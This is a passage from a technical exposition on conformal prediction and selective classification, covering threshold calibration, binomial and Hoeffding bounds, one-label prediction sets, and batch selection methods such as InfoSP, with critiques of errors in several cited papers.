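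Coarser labels shorten the answer, but not the list of possibilities it covers. Researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B when a building called 7 Lincoln Square was completed, which was in 1979. The standard method returned six years between 1979 and 2019. At α = 0.10, a single interval had to cover all 41 years from 1979 to 2019. Allowing two intervals reduced the total to 24 years, and allowing four reduced it to eight. For one photograph at α = 0.05, the guarantee held, but a single label had to be "whole", a WordNet category too broad to be useful because it includes both animals and man-made objects.

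The usefulness of a group name depends on which classes the user needs to tell apart. For the skin mark described earlier, "harmless mark" would cover mole and age spot, with a total probability of 0.95, and would still separate them from melanoma, which is the distinction that matters most. A name that covered both moles and melanomas would be just as short but would hide that distinction.

den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, object that Zhang and colleagues make the user fix m in advance, and that the search may become slow for large hierarchies. They minimise the number of names plus β times the number of individual classes those names include, so the length of the answer can vary with the input. A high β favours specific names and a low β favours few names. Their method calibrates many ways of dividing up the hierarchy and picks the best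 resulting set for each input, with a statistical correction because choosing among sets after seeing them could otherwise lower the set coverage. In a user study that they call preliminary, people's preferences matched the hierarchical sets better than the ordinary ones.

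## How a confidence threshold bounds the error of a single prediction

A selective classifier suits a user who has to act on exactly one class, since shorter sets and coarser labels do not help her. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe it as an ordinary classifier f paired with a selection function g, which equals 1 for the inputs the system answers and 0 for those it refers. Usually g is 1 when the confidence score is at least a threshold τ.

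Only three thresholds make a difference in the 1,000-case example.

| Threshold τ | Groups answered | Acceptance rate | Mistakes | Joint error | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | A | 60% | 12 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.80 | A and B | 85% | 62 | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.50 | A, B and C | 100% | 137 | 13.7% | 13.7% |

A user who knew these figures could read the right threshold off the table: 0.80 for a 10% limit on selective risk, 0.98 for a 5% limit. In practice she has only a calibration set. Its error counts vary by chance, and if she tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, she will tend to pick one that was lucky. The methods below correct for both problems. (Chow's rule instead computes τ from the costs of a mistake and a refusal.)

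The guarantees hold for any confidence score, but a score that ranks inputs badly makes them much less useful. Suppose the scores in the example were random numbers. Selective risk would be 13.7% at every threshold, so no threshold could meet a 10% limit and the system would refer every case. Under a 10% limit on joint error, the system could still answer about 73% of cases, because 73% of 13.7% is 10%, but 13.7% of those answers would be wrong, the same rate as with no threshold.

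### Calibrating for joint error

Conformal risk control can limit joint error because raising τ never adds an accepted mistake. It works as follows:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and include the option of referring everything.
2. For each candidate τ, count the calibration examples whose score is at least τ and whose top class is wrong. Call this number e(τ).
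3. Use the smallest τ for which (e(τ) + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

The calibration set is again the earlier batch of 1,000 labelled cases. For α = 0.10, the threshold 0.80 passes because 63/1,001 is 6.3%, and 0.50 fails because 138/1,001 is 13.8%, so the system answers groups A and B. For α = 0.05, it answers only group A. For α = 0.01, it refers every case, because even answering only group A gives 13/1,001, or 1.3%.

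The joint error of 6.2% is well below the 10% limit because every case in group C has the same score, so the system has to accept all of them or none. If their scores had small random differences, the threshold could fall until the system had accepted 99 mistakes. It would then answer about 924 cases, with a joint error of 9.9% and a selective risk of 10.7%. A 10% limit on joint error therefore does not keep selective risk below 10%, even when the system answers most cases.

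Angelopoulos (2026) gives a short proof of the guarantee in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. Suppose we knew whether the top class was right for the new case as well as for the n calibration examples. We could then choose the smallest threshold at which accepted mistakes make up at most a share α of all n + 1 cases. By exchangeability, the new case is no more likely than any other to be one of those mistakes, so its probability of being one is at most α. The real procedure cannot use the new outcome, so it adds 1 to the count of accepted mistakes, as if the new case were one. This makes its threshold at least as high as the ideal one. Raising a threshold cannot create an accepted mistake, so the probability that the new case is one is still at most α.

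The same procedure is also a form of split conformal prediction, in which each example is assigned its confidence score if the top class is wrong and 0 if it is right. An accepted mistake is an example whose assigned number reaches τ, so the rank argument for prediction sets applies. The actual joint error therefore varies with the calibration set, just as coverage does. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.10, it is typically between 8% and 12%, as long as the scores are not tied and the classifier makes enough mistakes to reach the limit.

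*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) proposes a way to tighten the method but keeps its requirements. Losses must be bounded, a more cautious action must never have a larger loss, and the most cautious action must always meet the target. For joint error, the most cautious action is to refer every case, which produces no errors.

### When a limit on joint error is empty

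Joint error can never exceed the acceptance rate, because the system has to accept a case before it can make an accepted mistake. If the acceptance rate is at or below α, the limit therefore holds even if every answer is wrong. More generally, a joint error of at most α and an acceptance rate of a imply only that

selective risk ≤ α ÷ a.

With α = 0.10, the error rate among the answers is at most 11% when the system answers 90% of inputs, 20% when it answers half and 50% when it answers a fifth. When it answers a tenth, the limit is 100%, which rules out no error rate.

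This occurs in practice when the task is hard and the calibration set is small. In Basu's experiment on NyayaBench v2, one method with α = 0.10 accepted 3.4% of the 146 test requests, which is five. All five could have been wrong without breaking the guarantee. They were all correct, but with 90% confidence, five correct answers rule out only a selective risk above 37%.

A limit on joint error can be true but useless, because joint error counts every refusal as a success. A classifier that refused all 22 calibration examples would have no errors in 22 trials, which is enough to certify a joint error below 10% with 90% confidence, even though it never gave an answer.

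A user might compensate by setting a lower α. If she wants a selective risk of 10% and expects the system to answer half of all inputs, she can ask for a joint error of 5%. But the stricter limit may raise the threshold and reduce the acceptance rate, so she would have to lower α again. She would also have to allow for sampling error in the acceptance rate. Counting mistakes among only the accepted examples is more direct.

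### Why selective risk needs a different method

Raising τ can increase selective risk, because it removes correct answers as well as mistakes. Suppose the scores in the example were not true probabilities, and the classifier gave a score of 0.999 to 20 of the cases in group A, including 4 of the group's 12 mistakes. Raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.999 would reduce joint error from 1.2% to 0.4% but increase selective risk from 2% to 20%. This can happen in practice, because neural networks make some mistakes with very high confidence. It can also happen by chance in a calibration sample. If the top class is wrong for the highest-scoring example, the measured selective risk at the highest threshold is 100%.

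Selective risk can be rewritten as an average over all inputs, which makes the difficulty clearer. It is at most α exactly when

P(accepted and Ŷ ≠ Y) − α · P(accepted) ≤ 0.

Each accepted mistake adds 1 − α to this balance, and each accepted correct answer subtracts α. With α = 0.10, nine correct answers offset one mistake. Raising the threshold can remove some of the nine and leave the mistake, which makes the balance worse. Because this can happen, the last step of the proof for joint error fails.

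*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives an example in which the method exceeds its limit by an arbitrary amount because the loss sometimes rises as the threshold rises. The paper restores the guarantee by replacing each example's loss at τ with its largest loss at τ or any higher threshold, but this is useful only if the original loss nearly always falls as the threshold rises. It doesn't work for selective risk, because some higher threshold always refuses a given correct answer. Correct answers then no longer offset wrong ones, so no threshold can pass.

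### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* avoids the problem by testing each threshold separately. The test for τ starts from the hypothesis that its selective risk is above α, and τ qualifies only if the calibration data contradict this. The usual procedure is:

1. Before looking at the calibration labels, list the candidate thresholds from highest to lowest.
2. At the current threshold, count the accepted calibration examples, m, and the mistakes among them, e.
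3. Compute the probability of seeing e or fewer mistakes in m trials if each trial had a probability α of being a mistake.
4. If this probability is at most δ, the threshold passes. Move to the next lower threshold and repeat.
5. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed. If none passed, refer everything.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe the same test using an upper bound. For each threshold, they compute the highest selective risk compatible with the data at confidence level 1 − δ, and they move down the list as long as this bound is at most α. For the 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.10, the bound is about 3.0% at a threshold of 0.98, 8.6% at 0.80 and 15.2% at 0.50. With α = 0.10, the first two thresholds pass and the third fails, so the system answers groups A and B.

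Testing many thresholds would normally increase the chance that a bad one, whose true selective risk is above α, passes by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order makes this correction unnecessary. The procedure can end at a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound holds however many thresholds come later, and even if selective risk rises and falls along the list.

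The order in which thresholds are tested affects how many inputs the system can answer. Starting from the highest threshold is sensible if higher scores usually mean fewer mistakes, but very high thresholds may accept so few examples that no test could pass, and the procedure would stop immediately. The ImageNet experiment in *Learn then Test*, which used 5,000 calibration images, α = 0.15 and δ = 0.10, therefore dropped thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. With 25 accepted images, a threshold passes if at most one prediction is wrong. *Learn then Test* also describes a version that starts from several points on the list and divides δ among them, which helps when nobody knows in advance where selective risk is lowest.

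The test's binomial formula is valid only if the accepted examples are independent draws. The test also requires more data than the joint-error method. With 100 calibration cases in the same proportions as the example, group A has 60 cases and one mistake, which is enough to pass at α = δ = 0.10. Groups A and B together have 85 cases and six mistakes. Their error rate is 7.1%, but the upper bound is about 12%, so the threshold that accepts both groups fails, and the system answers 60% of inputs instead of 85%. Conformal risk control for joint error would accept both groups on the same data, since 7/101 is 6.9%, which is below 10%.

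*When to Forget* (2026) applies fixed-order tests outside classification, to rules that a software agent uses to edit its working context. It tests each rule for two risks, with a limit of 20% on each and 95% confidence overall. If no rule passes, the agent leaves its context unchanged. According to the paper, the risks need not rise or fall steadily from one rule to the next.

### How many accepted examples a limit requires

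Even a perfect record has to be long enough. If the selective risk were α, the probability of no mistakes in m accepted examples would be (1 − α)^m. A threshold with no observed mistakes therefore passes when

(1 − α)^m ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.10 and no observed mistakes, m must be at least 45 for a 5% limit and at least 230 for a 1% limit. Each observed mistake raises these minimums.

| Mistakes observed | Accepted examples needed for a 10% limit | For a 5% limit | For a 1% limit |
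|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 38 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 52 | 105 | 531 |
| 5 | 91 | 184 | 926 |

These minimums are for 90% confidence and count only accepted examples, so the calibration set has to be larger. If the system answers 30% of inputs, getting 230 accepted examples requires about 770 labelled ones. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99.9% only triples the minimum, to 135 accepted examples for a 5% limit and 688 for a 1% limit.

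The choice of bound can matter much more. Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds the same margin to the measured error rate however few mistakes there were. With this formula, no mistakes and 90% confidence, it takes 116 examples to certify an error rate of at most 10%, and more than 11,500 to certify 1%. Basu's advice to collect about 120 verified examples before using a cache with a 10% limit comes from this formula. An exact binomial test would require only 22 examples if none of them were accepted mistakes. Refused examples count towards the total because Basu's limit is on joint error.

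Geifman and El-Yaniv applied an exact binomial bound to deep networks in 2017, before *Learn then Test*. Their algorithm sorts the calibration examples by confidence score and searches for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 steps, and the algorithm divides δ by 13 to account for testing 13 thresholds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was 93.5% accurate without a threshold. With a 1% limit on selective risk, it classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it classified 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

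However, the paper's reported bounds do not match its stated confidence level of 99.9%. For the 1% limit, the network accepted about 3,900 of roughly 5,000 calibration images and made about 31 mistakes on them, and the paper gives an upper bound of 0.99%. If the true selective risk were 0.99%, a sample of that size would contain 31 or fewer mistakes about 12% of the time, far more often than the 0.1% that the confidence level allows. The bound should have been about 1.3%, or 1.5% after dividing δ by 13. This does not affect the test results, which were measured directly on images that the search did not use.

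### An average guarantee for selective risk

Fixed-order testing is cautious because its guarantee holds at a stated confidence level. Angelopoulos (2026) looked for a guarantee that holds on average, like the one for joint error, and studied the simplest rule, which is to use the lowest threshold at which the selective risk measured on the calibration set is at most α.

This rule can exceed α on average, but not by much if the threshold is stable. Sort the scores of all n + 1 examples, and let K be the largest number of places by which the threshold moves when any one example is removed. Angelopoulos proves that the balance of mistakes and correct answers exceeds its limit by at most

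2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] ÷ (n + 1).

With α = 0.10, 1,000 calibration examples and an average movement of five places, the excess is 0.9 percentage points. This is a share of all inputs, so converting it to selective risk means dividing by the acceptance rate, a step the paper's corollary omits. K is usually small when the score ranks inputs well, because selective risk then crosses α steeply and removing one example moves the threshold little. If selective risk stays close to α over a long range of thresholds, removing one example can move the threshold a long way.

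Nobody knows E[K] in advance. Angelopoulos estimates the excess by resampling the calibration set and applying the rule to the new samples. He leaves a proof that this estimate is reliable to future work. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy on accepted images, the estimate was 0.6 percentage points. Over 100 repetitions, the simple rule's average accuracy was slightly below 90%, and that of a version with α reduced by the estimate was slightly above. *Learn then Test* with δ = 0.10 was much more conservative, and its results varied more.

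A user who will calibrate only once has reason to prefer the cautious method, despite the extra referrals. (Another family of methods limits the share of mistakes within a batch of selected cases.)

### Basu's comparison of the two guarantees

Few papers apply set guarantees and single-answer guarantees to the same data. Basu does so in a paper dated 11 March 2026 and concludes that a system that must give one answer should use selective prediction. The conclusion is right, but the table meant to demonstrate it contains errors.

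Basu trained the 22-million-parameter text classifier on eight examples per class. MASSIVE provided 1,102 requests across eight intents, and NyayaBench v2 provided 280 requests across 20 intents. For two larger collections, CLINC-150 (150 intents) and Banking77 (77 intents), Basu simulated confidence scores to match published accuracy instead of running the classifier. Half of each collection served as the calibration set and half as the test set.

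The main experiment compared nine bounds. Four of them, at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, gave these acceptance rates:

| Bound | MASSIVE | NyayaBench v2 | CLINC-150 (simulated) | Banking77 (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, δ divided among 100 thresholds | 73.8% | none | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| Hoeffding, fixed order | 94.0% | 3.4% | 94.3% | 80.2% |
| Exact binomial, fixed order | 100.0% | 18.5% | 95.2% | 81.8% |
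| Betting, fixed order | 96.0% | 18.5% | 95.5% | 81.2% |

The fixed order made a large difference on MASSIVE. With 549 calibration requests, Hoeffding's margin is 7.9 percentage points when δ is divided among 100 thresholds and 4.6 points when it is not. With a 10% limit on joint error, the measured joint error can therefore be at most 2.1% in the first case and 5.4% in the second. The simulated collections are much larger, so the margins are small and all four bounds give similar results.

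The betting bound treats the calibration examples as a series of bets against a candidate error rate, and rules the rate out once the winnings are large enough. Basu calls it the tightest of the bounds that use no outside data, but the exact binomial bound accepted more requests on MASSIVE and Banking77 at this α. Basu's proposal starts the bets from error rates measured on another dataset. On NyayaBench v2, this increased acceptance from 5.5% to 6.9% at α = 0.05, which was two more requests, and did not change it at α = 0.10. The printed proof for the proposal also assumes that the mean loss is at least m and then uses the opposite inequality. The exact binomial bound is simpler and does not depend on that proof.

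In testing, no bound was exceeded on the two collections with real scores. On the simulated collections, 9 of 324 combinations of method and settings exceeded their bound, each by less than one percentage point. A guarantee with 80% to 95% confidence allows for occasional failures. Basu attributes these failures to the artificial scores, but the bounds do not require realistic scores.

In the comparison with conformal prediction, the prediction sets use the simplest score, and the single predictions use Hoeffding's bound, with thresholds tested in a fixed order. A dash means no threshold passed.

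| α | Labels per set: MASSIVE | NyayaBench v2 | Set coverage: MASSIVE | NyayaBench v2 | Acceptance rate: MASSIVE | NyayaBench v2 | Joint error: MASSIVE | NyayaBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 97.8% | 100.0% | – | – | – | – |
| 0.02 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 96.4% | 100.0% | – | – | – | – |
| 0.05 | 1.37 | 1.26 | 94.8% | 98.6% | 51.5% | – | 0.2% | – |
| 0.10 | 1.67 | 1.91 | 90.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 3.4% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
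| 0.15 | 1.99 | 2.56 | 85.9% | 91.8% | 100.0% | 18.5% | 9.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.20 | 2.32 | 4.77 | 81.2% | 80.1% | 100.0% | 26.0% | 9.0% | 4.8% |

The set sizes in the table cannot be right. Raising α lowers the threshold q̂, which can only remove labels from a set, so the average size has to fall or stay the same. The reported average instead doubles on MASSIVE and more than quadruples on NyayaBench v2.

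The first two rows for NyayaBench v2 are impossible for another reason. If every set contains the true class and the average set has one label, then every set consists of the true class alone. With the simplest score, a one-label set always contains the top class, so the classifier would have to be right on every test request. Yet the table's last row has a joint error of 4.8%, or seven wrong answers among the 38 accepted requests, and elsewhere the paper gives the classifier's error rate on this dataset as 44%.

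All 12 set sizes match a simple formula to within rounding:

1 + (number of classes − 1) × (1 − set coverage).

For MASSIVE at α = 0.10, this is 1 + 7 × 0.096, or 1.67. The formula would be correct if every set that contained the true class had one label and every set that missed it listed all the classes, but this is impossible because a set that lists all the classes always contains the true one. The sizes were most likely calculated from hits and misses, not by counting the labels in actual sets.

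The single-answer columns look sound. Their percentages correspond to whole numbers of test requests, and acceptance rises with α as it should. But the text wrongly refers to a "guaranteed risk of 6.3%" on MASSIVE. The guarantee is a joint error of at most 10%, with 90% confidence, and Basu measured 6.3% on the test requests. That corresponds to 35 mistakes in 520 answers, a selective risk of 6.7%. Because those requests weren't used to choose the threshold, a binomial bound on them is also valid, and it puts the selective risk below about 8.4% with 90% confidence. At α = 0.15 and 0.20 the system answered everything, because the classifier was wrong on only 9.0% of all requests.

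Basu's argument does not depend on the faulty columns, because the two guarantees differ by definition, whatever the average set size. But the table cannot support the claim that conformal sets are too large for this task. The classifier was right on 91% of the MASSIVE requests, so one label per request would have been enough for 90% set coverage. Correctly computed sets might therefore have had a single label for most requests, and users would have had trouble distinguishing them from the selective classifier's answers.

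## Whether a one-label set can be used as the answer

A user may want to act on a prediction set when it holds exactly one class, and refer only the inputs whose sets are empty or longer. This policy turns a conformal method into a selective classifier that accepts an input if its set has one label. Set coverage of 90% does not guarantee that 90% of the one-label sets are right, although it does limit the errors in a weaker way.

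### What set coverage implies

A wrong one-label set misses the true class, so it is one of the misses that set coverage already limits:

P(|C(X)| = 1 and Y ∉ C(X)) ≤ P(Y ∉ C(X)) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the joint error of the one-label policy. A user who only needs a limit on joint error therefore gets it from the prediction sets without further calibration. Dividing by the share of one-label sets gives

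selective risk ≤ α ÷ P(|C(X)| = 1).

This limit can be weak. When Wang, Sun and Dobriban ran SOCOP on TissueMNIST, only about 36% of the sets had fewer than two labels. Set coverage of 95% then limits the error rate among the one-label sets to about 14%.

Misses also occur in empty sets and in sets with several labels, and the coverage guarantee limits only the total number of misses. The table shows where the misses fall in the 1,000-case example for three ways of building sets with a 90% target. The counts are expected values, rounded to whole cases.

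| Rule | One-label sets | Wrong one-label sets | Selective risk | Misses in other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest score | 850 | 62 | 7.3% | 30 with two labels |
| APS score | 634 | 28 | 4.4% | 49 empty, 23 with two or three labels |
| Top class or full list | 926 | 100 | 10.8% | none |

All three rules satisfy the same guarantee, but an answer from the last rule is more than twice as likely to be wrong as an answer from APS. The last rule lists all five classes for 74 of the cases in group C and returns only the top class for everything else. All 100 misses are therefore one-label sets, and the selective risk equals its upper limit of 0.10 ÷ 0.926. APS does best here partly because 49 of its misses are empty sets, which its random term produces on easy cases in group A.

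### The exact error rate with two classes

With two classes, every miss is either an empty set or a wrong one-label set. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use this fact to work out the error rate of the one-label sets. If the sets miss the true class with probability exactly α, then

α = P(empty set) + P(one-label set and wrong).

Subtracting the empty sets and dividing by the share of one-label sets gives

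selective risk = (α − P(empty set)) ÷ P(one-label set).

The miss rate is exactly α if the method breaks ties between scores at random. Otherwise the rate can be lower, and the formula gives an upper limit.

The formula implies that one-label sets are wrong more often than α if some sets contain both labels and none is empty. For example, a two-class classifier with a top-class accuracy of 80% needs both labels for at least 20% of inputs to reach 90% set coverage. At most 80% of the sets then have one label, and at least 12.5% of those are wrong. If a third of the inputs need both labels, 15% of the one-label sets are wrong. The policy improves on the original error rate of 20% but does not reduce it to 10%.

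With two classes and the simplest score, the one-label policy is a confidence threshold. As long as no set is empty, a set has one label exactly when the top class has a probability above q̂. If q̂ is 0.85, the policy accepts the same inputs as a selective classifier with a threshold of 0.85. But the conformal procedure picks the threshold so that misses make up 10% of all inputs, while the user wanted wrong answers to make up at most 10% of the answers.

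A useful feature of the formula is that the user can estimate selective risk on new cases without knowing their true classes. Suppose that n new inputs produce e empty sets and s one-label sets. The estimate is

(nα − e) ÷ s.

If 1,000 inputs at α = 0.10 produce 20 empty sets and 700 one-label sets, the estimated selective risk is 80/700, or 11.4%. This estimate approaches the true value as the number of inputs grows, provided that the miss rate is α. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call it unbiased, but a ratio with a random denominator is generally biased.

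In split conformal prediction, the miss rate varies with the calibration set, and dividing it by the share of one-label sets to get the selective risk magnifies that variation. If 40% of the sets have one label, a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points in the miss rate becomes more than 3 points in the selective risk. According to Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, earlier papers that used nearly the same formula omitted the adjustment for this variation, so their error rates are approximately right only for large calibration sets.

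The paper's appendix therefore adds a version with a stated confidence level. It builds the sets at a lower error level,

α̃ = α − √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n),

where n is now the size of the calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration draw, the actual miss rate is then at most α. The same reasoning as before gives

selective risk ≤ (α − P(empty set)) ÷ P(one-label set),

with both shares taken from the sets built at level α̃. The appendix puts α̃ in the numerator instead of α, which makes the stated limit too low. For 500 calibration examples, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, α̃ is about 4.5%. If 70% of the sets have one label and none is empty, the printed formula gives a limit of 6.5%, while the argument supports only 14.3%. The printed limit holds when the actual miss rate is below α̃, and by the Beta distribution that happens for about 58% of calibration sets, not 95%. The discrepancy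 shrinks as the calibration set grows, because α̃ approaches α.

The formula for α̃ is also stricter than necessary. The exact Beta calculation allows an error level of about 7.8%, which produces more one-label sets and so lowers the limit on selective risk.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues illustrate the identity on three two-class datasets. On one, about the biodegradability of chemicals, they used full conformal prediction with a nearest-neighbour score. At most about 40% of the sets had one label at any error level, so the policy would refer at least about 60% of cases. On a dataset of spam and legitimate emails, very low error rates were possible, though perhaps only with too many referrals. The curves don't test the identity, because they were calculated from the formula and not from a count of wrong answers.

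The curves also show that the same referral rate can occur at two error rates. At a very low α most sets have both labels, and at a very high α most are empty, so the share of one-label sets rises and then falls as α increases. The paper recommends the lower of the two error levels. A theorem about one fixed α does not cover a user who picks α from the curve, because that user is choosing among many thresholds after seeing data.

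With more than two classes, sets of two or more labels can also miss. These misses use up part of α, and the exact formula becomes

selective risk = (α − P(empty set) − P(several labels and wrong)) ÷ P(one-label set).

The new term is unknown without labels, and leaving it out turns the two-class formula into an upper limit. For the APS sets in the 1,000-case example, the limit is (0.10 − 0.049) ÷ 0.634, or 8.0%, while the actual rate is 4.4%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest splitting a task with many classes into yes-or-no questions, one for each class. This gives each question its own exact error rate, but they do not derive one for the combined answer.

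### The objection from medical imaging

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, call the one-label policy an incorrect use of conformal prediction. They describe two possible results for a two-class task, both with exactly 90% set coverage. In the first, 80% of inputs get only the right label, 10% get only the wrong label and 10% get both. In the second, 10% get only the wrong label and 90% get both. The one-label sets are wrong 11% of the time (10/90) in the first case and 100% of the time in the second. A classifier that was unsure about 90% of inputs and confidently wrong about the rest could produce the second result.

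Their experiments used two collections of medical images. HAM10K contains photographs of seven skin conditions, and CAMELYON17 contains tissue slides from five clinics, which they cut into small patches and sorted into two classes, tumour or not. They trained five networks on each collection and built the prediction sets with the APS score, using 500 calibration images for HAM10K and 1,000 for CAMELYON17. They drew ten calibration sets for each network and averaged the results. The top class was right for 77.8% of the HAM10K images and 97.6% of the CAMELYON17 images from the clinics used in training.

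On HAM10K, overall set coverage was close to the target but varied widely with set size. One-label sets contained the true label more often than the target required, so using them as answers would have looked safe. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network, not the conformal procedure, because the network's most confident predictions tend to be its most accurate. A user could get the same benefit by ranking inputs by confidence score. They also found that the share of one-label sets fell as the coverage target rose, so a higher target leaves fewer answers to act on.

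The two-class formula suggests that the HAM10K result depends on having more than two classes. With seven classes, many misses can fall in sets with several labels. In a two-class task, a set with both labels always contains the true one, so every miss falls in a one-label set or an empty set. If no sets are empty, the one-label sets can at best match the target.

Mehrtens and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that conformal prediction offers no control over the accuracy of one-label sets. It limits to α the probability that a set has exactly one label and that label is wrong. With two classes, the user can also calculate the average error rate of one-label sets from counts she can observe. They are right that she cannot choose that error rate directly, because changing α also changes the shares of one-label and empty sets.

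They recommend the fixed-order test for selective risk described by Angelopoulos and Bates, and tried it on the same two collections. As the system referred more images, the accuracy the test could certify rose at first, then fell because too few accepted calibration images remained. With 1,000 calibration images on CAMELYON17, referring more than about 40% of images did not raise the certified accuracy any further. The test could certify higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images.

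Mehrtens and colleagues cite two publications for the one-label policy and say that both raise a classifier's accuracy by using only the sets with one label. One is a 2022 pathology paper by Henrik Olsson and colleagues, *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. The policy is a reasonable way to divide work between a model and a pathologist, because a one-label set means that the calibration data ruled out every other class, and the doubtful cases go to someone who can examine them. The objection is about what the set guarantee proves for the accepted cases, and it does not show that the accepted diagnoses in the pathology paper were inaccurate.

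A hospital that already uses the policy can obtain the missing guarantee with a second labelled sample. Once the hospital has fixed q̂, the one-label rule does not depend on the new data, so an exact binomial bound on the error rate among accepted cases is valid. If 1,000 fresh cases produced the 850 one-label sets and 62 errors in the table, selective risk would be below 8.6% with 90% confidence. This requires more labels, and the bound may be above the hospital's limit. Several methods avoid that by building the selection into the procedure.

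### Selecting cases from a batch

The first group of methods applies when many cases arrive together. Suppose a laboratory has 200 tissue samples and wants to report some as tumours without review. For each sample, it can compute the conformal p-value of the class "healthy", where a low value is evidence against that class. Reporting every sample with a p-value of at most 0.10 would not keep the share of false reports below 10%, because up to 20 of the 200 samples could be healthy and have p-values that low, and there might be only 25 reports in all.

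The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995 for testing many hypotheses, solves this by making the cut-off depend on the number of reports. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest ℓ for which the ℓ-th p-value is at most αℓ/m, and selects the first ℓ cases. If the laboratory selects 40 of its 200 samples with α = 0.10, all 40 have p-values of at most 0.10 × 40/200, or 0.02. On average, at most 2% of the 200 samples, or four, are healthy and have a p-value that low, and four false reports out of 40 is 10%.

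This limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected value of the number of false reports divided by the number of reports, with the ratio set to zero when there are no reports. The calculation above treats the cut-off as fixed, but it depends on the data. The p-values also depend on one another because they share a calibration set. A full proof has to deal with both. Jin and Candès proposed this kind of selection with conformal p-values in 2023 to find cases whose outcome exceeds a chosen benchmark.

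Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, extend the idea to prediction sets. The user first defines which sets are informative, for example those with at most one label. Their method, InfoSP, then selects cases and builds their sets so that the false coverage rate is at most α. This is the expected share of selected cases whose set misses the true class. For one-label sets, the procedure amounts to the following:

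1. Build the sets for all m cases at error level α, and keep the cases whose set has at most one label.
2. Multiply α by the share of the m cases that remain, and rebuild their sets at this lower level.
3. Drop every case whose set now has more than one label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more cases drop out.

Lowering the level can only add labels, so the sets that still have one label have passed a stricter test than at the original level. The result is the same as applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the cases' second-largest p-values. A case's second-largest p-value is the lowest level at which its set has at most one label.

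In the 1,000-case example, with the simplest score and α = 0.10, step 1 keeps the 850 cases in groups A and B, which lowers the level to 0.085. The second label in group B has a p-value of 93/1,001, or about 0.093. This is above the new level, so all 250 sets in that group now have at least two labels and drop out. The level then falls to 0.06, at which group A still gets one label per case. InfoSP therefore answers 600 cases and gets 2.0% of them wrong, well below the 10% limit.

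A selected case can also have an empty set, which InfoSP counts as informative and as a miss. Removing these cases afterwards cannot raise the share of misses, because it subtracts the same number from the misses and from the selected cases.

Because InfoSP can be this cautious, Gazin and colleagues offer a second version, InfoSCOP. It uses one part of the calibration set to find a rule for removing unpromising cases, then applies that rule to the rest of the calibration set and to the new cases. It computes p-values from the remaining calibration cases and runs InfoSP. Suppose the rule found on half of the calibration set keeps only inputs with a confidence score of at least 0.80. The other half has 425 such cases, and the top class is wrong in 31 of them. The second label in group B now has a p-value of 32/426, or 7.5%, and the level stays at 0.10 because every remaining new case has a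 one-label set. InfoSCOP therefore answers all 850 cases in groups A and B.

The improvement comes from comparing accepted cases with accepted calibration cases. The hard cases in group C no longer affect the p-values, and the correction for selection is smaller because fewer cases drop out after the p-values are computed. However, the first step uses up part of the calibration set. Gazin and colleagues found large gains for some definitions of an informative set and none for others, such as one that excludes only the full list.

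Both methods need a calibration set large enough to produce small p-values, because with n calibration examples no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1). If α is 0.05 and only 2% of a batch should be selected, the cut-off is 0.001, which requires at least 999 calibration examples.

The false coverage rate also depends on the size of the batch. In a batch of one, the share of wrong answers is 1 if the method selects the case and misses, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is then the joint error, and InfoSP reduces to the original policy of accepting any one-label set at level α. In a large batch with many selected cases, the false coverage rate is close to selective risk. Between these extremes, batches with no selected cases count as error-free, so the average can be low even when the error rate in the other batches is high. The guarantee is useful to a laboratory that processes hundreds of samples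 overnight, but adds little for a voice assistant that answers requests one by one.

### Selecting first and then building the set

*Selective Conformal Risk Control*, or SCRC, handles cases one at a time. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, first accept or refer an input according to its confidence score, then build a prediction set for each accepted input from the accepted calibration examples. The target is the set coverage among accepted cases, or more generally their average loss. (An earlier approach, *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, trains a model to return a set or abstain, then estimates its set coverage among accepted cases.)

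Selection can destroy exchangeability. Suppose there are three calibration cases, and the system accepts any case that scores at least as high as the second-highest of them. Barring ties, an accepted new case scores higher than the calibration case that sets the threshold. The new case is therefore never the least confident of the three accepted cases, whereas under exchangeability it would have a one in three chance of being so.

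That imbalance is mild and probably errs on the safe side, since more confident cases tend to be easier. A rule that uses the calibration labels can be seriously misleading. If the user sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring calibration mistake, every accepted calibration case is correct by construction, so their accuracy doesn't indicate how often accepted new cases will be wrong.

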